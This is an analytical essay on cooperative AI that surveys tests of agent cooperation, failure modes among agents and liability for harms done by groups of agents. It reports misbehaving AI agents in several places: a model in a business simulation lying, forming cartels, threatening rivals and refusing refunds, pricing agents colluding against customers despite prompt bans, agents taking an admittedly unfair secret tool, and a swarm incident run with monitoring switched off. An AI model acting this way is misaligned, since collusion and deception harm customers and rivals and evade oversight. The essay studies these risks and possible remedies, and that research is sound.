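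The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* advises against using the prisoner's dilemma to test cooperation. Language models have probably read about the game in training, their answers change with the wording, and they may notice that they are being tested. The article also says that current models are not very strategic, so their cooperation may only reflect incompetence. The sabotage and rigged contests in Anthropic's experiments make this last objection less convincing now, but the others still hold.

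The article instead proposes measuring 27 separate properties of each agent, including patience, spite, keeping commitments even when breaking them would benefit the agent, and willingness to punish others for breaking rules. The list draws on nearly every family of definition, which seems sensible while nobody knows which properties matter. But these are again properties of single agents, so the article proposes simulating whole groups to check that they behave as their members' scores suggest.

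### Better at cooperating, but with whom?

Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020), in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, proposed a research programme to make machines, and people using machines, better at cooperating. They named four things that cooperation needs:

- understanding what other agents believe, want and can do
- communicating with them, even when there is reason for mistrust
- making commitments that others can rely on
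- institutions, from informal norms to legal systems

Dafoe and several co-authors repeated the call in *Cooperative AI*, a 2021 commentary in Nature that asks scientists to reconceive artificial intelligence as "deeply social". They thought cooperative intelligence was unlikely to appear as a by-product of other research, according to the University of Waterloo's *Kate Larson and her colleagues publish commentary in Nature* (2021). The Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds such work, started with a commitment of $15 million.

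The 2020 paper defines social intelligence as the ability of groups to cooperate effectively, whereas Conte treats it as a property of the individual agent. The choice of definition affects what a developer should work on. Under Conte's view, the developer has to retrain the agent to increase social intelligence, but under the 2020 paper's definition, a better queue or a fairer auction can increase it without changing any agent.

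Hammond and colleagues sort group failures by whether anyone wants the agents to cooperate and whether the agents have the same goals. *Miscoordination* is a failure to cooperate among agents with the same goal, as when two robots meet in an aisle and both swerve to the same side. *Conflict* is a failure to cooperate among agents whose goals partly differ, as in the loading bay. *Collusion* is the only one of these failures in which the agents cooperate.

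Their definition of conflict covers any outcome that could have been better for one agent without being worse for another, which makes it both broader and narrower than the everyday word. When both robots leave their crates and get 1 point each, the outcome counts as conflict because both could have had 3. When one robot exploits the other and they get 5 and 0, it does not count, because any improvement for the victim would leave the exploiter with less. A tester who counted only conflicts in this sense would therefore give a perfect score to a group in which some robots always exploited the others.

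A remedy for one of these failures can make another worse. Hammond and colleagues point out that agents with the same goal can easily avoid miscoordination if one announces what it will do and the others adapt. Sellers can fix a price the same way. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), a larger model set a high price and the smaller model paired with it followed.

The same study found that collusion suffers when agents differ in patience, which suggests that a regulator could limit it by requiring less patient pricing agents. In the earlier examples, three shops could keep prices high only if their discount factor *d* was at least two-thirds, while the robots in the loading bay could keep cooperating if it was at least 0.5. A *d* of 0.3 would therefore prevent both price fixing and cooperation in the loading bay, while a *d* of 0.6 would prevent only the price fixing. With only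 two shops, however, the threshold for collusion is also 0.5, so no level of patience allows the robots to cooperate while stopping the shops from colluding.

Anderson argues that training agents to cooperate may lead to collusion, as OpenAI's training in delegation seems to have done in the July incident. If developers instead reward each agent for its own contribution, agents have a reason to claim credit, hide their work or leave the effort to others. Training agents to compete may lead to conflict.

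Anderson's best example is a remedy that misfired. Anthropic trained Claude to resist hostile agents, and in Vending Bench Arena it then lied, formed illegal cartels, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds. Cartels are collusion and threats are a cause of conflict, so the model got worse on both. The behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left the training out of Opus 4.8. But Anthropic also blamed some business-specific training and removed that too, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

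### Can developers train the skill without the willingness?

The natural reply is that an agent can be able to cooperate without being willing to collude. The foundation distinguishes *capabilities*, what an agent can do, from *propensities*, what it tends to do. It also wants to favour capabilities that help cooperation over those that are equally useful for deception and threats. Dafoe and colleagues suggest skill at plain talk as one candidate, which should help cooperation more than coercion because an agent can ignore talk that does it no good. Another is the ability to make contracts that bind several parties, which are less useful for making threats than promises an agent can make alone.

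Training agents to accept more requests from peers makes both proper and improper cooperation more likely, unless the agents can tell the two kinds of request apart and act on the difference. Suppose a proper job and an improper price agreement each need three agents to accept a peer's request. If each agent independently accepts any request with probability 0.5, the job and the agreement each succeed 12.5% of the time. If training raises that probability to 0.9, each succeeds 73% of the time. But if the agents accept 90% of proper requests and only 10% of improper ones, the job still succeeds 73% of the time, while the price agreement succeeds once in a thousand attempts.

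Skill and willingness can differ in existing models. In Yadav and colleagues' information exchange, Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 86% of the best possible result when it only had to answer requests, but 26% when it only had to make requests and submit the work. OpenAI's o3 showed the reverse pattern. However, the willingness here is willingness to help, and an agent that has it may help a cartel just as readily.

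In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2025) tested agents for both cooperation and collusion. In a prisoner's dilemma where one player moves first, GPT-4o cooperated 97% of the time as first mover, compared with 30% for people. The researchers then had pairs of agents set prices for competing products that cost 1 each to supply. Ordinary competition would lead to a price of 1.47, and a monopolist would charge 1.93. GPT-4o, the most cooperative agent in the games, was also the most collusive in the market, where it came close to the monopoly price when its instructions stressed long-run profit.

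Lu and colleagues also trained two other versions of GPT-4o, one to be self-interested and the other moral. The moral version set the lowest prices of the three. When its instructions stressed competition, it set prices well below 1.47. So a modest amount of training can reduce collusion, at least in a small experiment with three runs of 300 rounds.

The reason it worked is less clear. The moral version was supposed to base its choices on what would happen if everyone acted as it did. In an experiment that the foundation cites, agents that reasoned this way about a shared resource, such as the fish in a lake, used it more sustainably. But two sellers earn 44.6 between them if both charge 1.47 and 67.5 if both charge 1.93, so the same reasoning should lead a seller to raise its price. It helps preserve the fish because "everyone" includes all who depend on them, whereas in the market "everyone"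 leaves out the customers. The low prices are welcome, but they don't follow from the morality that Lu and colleagues meant to teach, so I would not rely on them elsewhere.

*Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026) found that improving the agents' instructions made them coordinate better and collude more stably, even in markets they had not seen before. This looks like evidence on the other side, but the experiment could not have separated coordination from collusion, because rival sellers who coordinate on price are colluding.

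More worryingly, a change in wording can easily alter this willingness. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026) offered agents based on twelve models a secret tool that gave them an unfair advantage. Some agreed that it was unfair and took it anyway. An agent that refused the tool when the offer called it unfair might accept the same tool when the offer didn't mention unfairness. Developers who train agents to refuse such offers may only be teaching them to react to the word "unfair".

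Instructions not to collude have a mixed record. GPT-5-mini responded to them in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*. Huang and colleagues found that agents often kept exploiting a profitable arrangement despite warnings when nothing in the environment enforced the rule. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) reports that in another study, enforcement reduced collusion but a ban written only into the prompt did not. I think this favours enforcement, and it also fits the view that the relations between agents matter as well as their dispositions.

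Dafoe and colleagues accept that the skills may be hard to train apart, partly because competition between groups may be a good way of learning to cooperate within them. They rely instead on the hypothesis that large and widely shared gains in cooperative skill do more good than harm. If everyone gets better at making threats, the gains largely cancel out, while gains in cooperation add up. This argument depends heavily on the gains being widely shared. Shops with pricing agents can combine against customers who have none, so the customers would need agents that can combine too.

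### Who answers for the group?

Suppose delivery robots from three firms each follow their own instructions on where to stop, and together they block a fire door. This results in £90,000 of damage that the firms didn't want and the robots hadn't planned.

Hammond and colleagues see two legal difficulties. The first is that a person is often liable only for failing to take reasonable care, and there is little case law on what developers and users ought to expect of agents. If none of the firms could have expected the blockage, perhaps none is liable. The second is that if they are liable, a court must divide the damages among them. Joint and several liability lets the victim claim the whole £90,000 from any one of the firms, leaving that firm to recover shares from the others, but this only helps if somebody is at fault.

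If the group counts as an agent, it could be at fault even if no member was. The three robots fail List and Pettit's conditions for group agency because they had no common goal and no common picture of the corridor. OpenAI's message board comes closer, since it had shared records, projects and assignments. Yet it is hard to see what holding the board responsible would achieve. Unlike a company, it had no money to pay damages and no managers to replace, and a company could use its swarm as an excuse to avoid blame. So even if a group of machines is an agent, someone with assets has to answer for what it does, which is roughly List's condition for allowing such systems in high-stakes settings.

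If the group is not an agent, the responsibility lies with people or with nobody. In the OpenAI case, we can judge the decisions people made without first settling whether the swarm was an agent. Anderson notes that the company had deliberately switched off monitoring for these tests and used models that refused fewer hacking requests.

The choice of definition does affect how a developer would fix the agents. Anderson suggests that they behaved worse together either because contact with the others made each agent worse, or because the swarm was itself an agent with worse aims than its members. If the first explanation is right, a developer would train agents to resist their peers. If the second is right, that might not be enough, and the developer would have to change or break up the organisation. Outsiders can do little to decide between the explanations because the company that produced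 the transcripts keeps the richest ones sealed, a complaint made in *The Crowd in the Machine* (2026).

For price fixing, the choice of definition could decide the case. A law that requires an agreement between the parties uses something like a definition based on communication, so it may not cover petrol stations whose software programs merely adapt to each other. A law based only on the pattern of prices would cover them, but it would also cover honest stations, whose prices rise and fall together because they all buy the same oil. Hammond and colleagues mention changing the market's rules as a remedy that avoids the question of intent. In one study, forcing sellers to choose from a coarser set of prices made collusion harder.

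Testing agents in groups may also change who is liable. In several published experiments, pricing agents kept prices high without exchanging a message, so a firm that installs such agents today will find it harder to argue that nobody could have expected this. Its lawyers may conclude that not testing its own agents in groups is safer, unless the law requires such tests.
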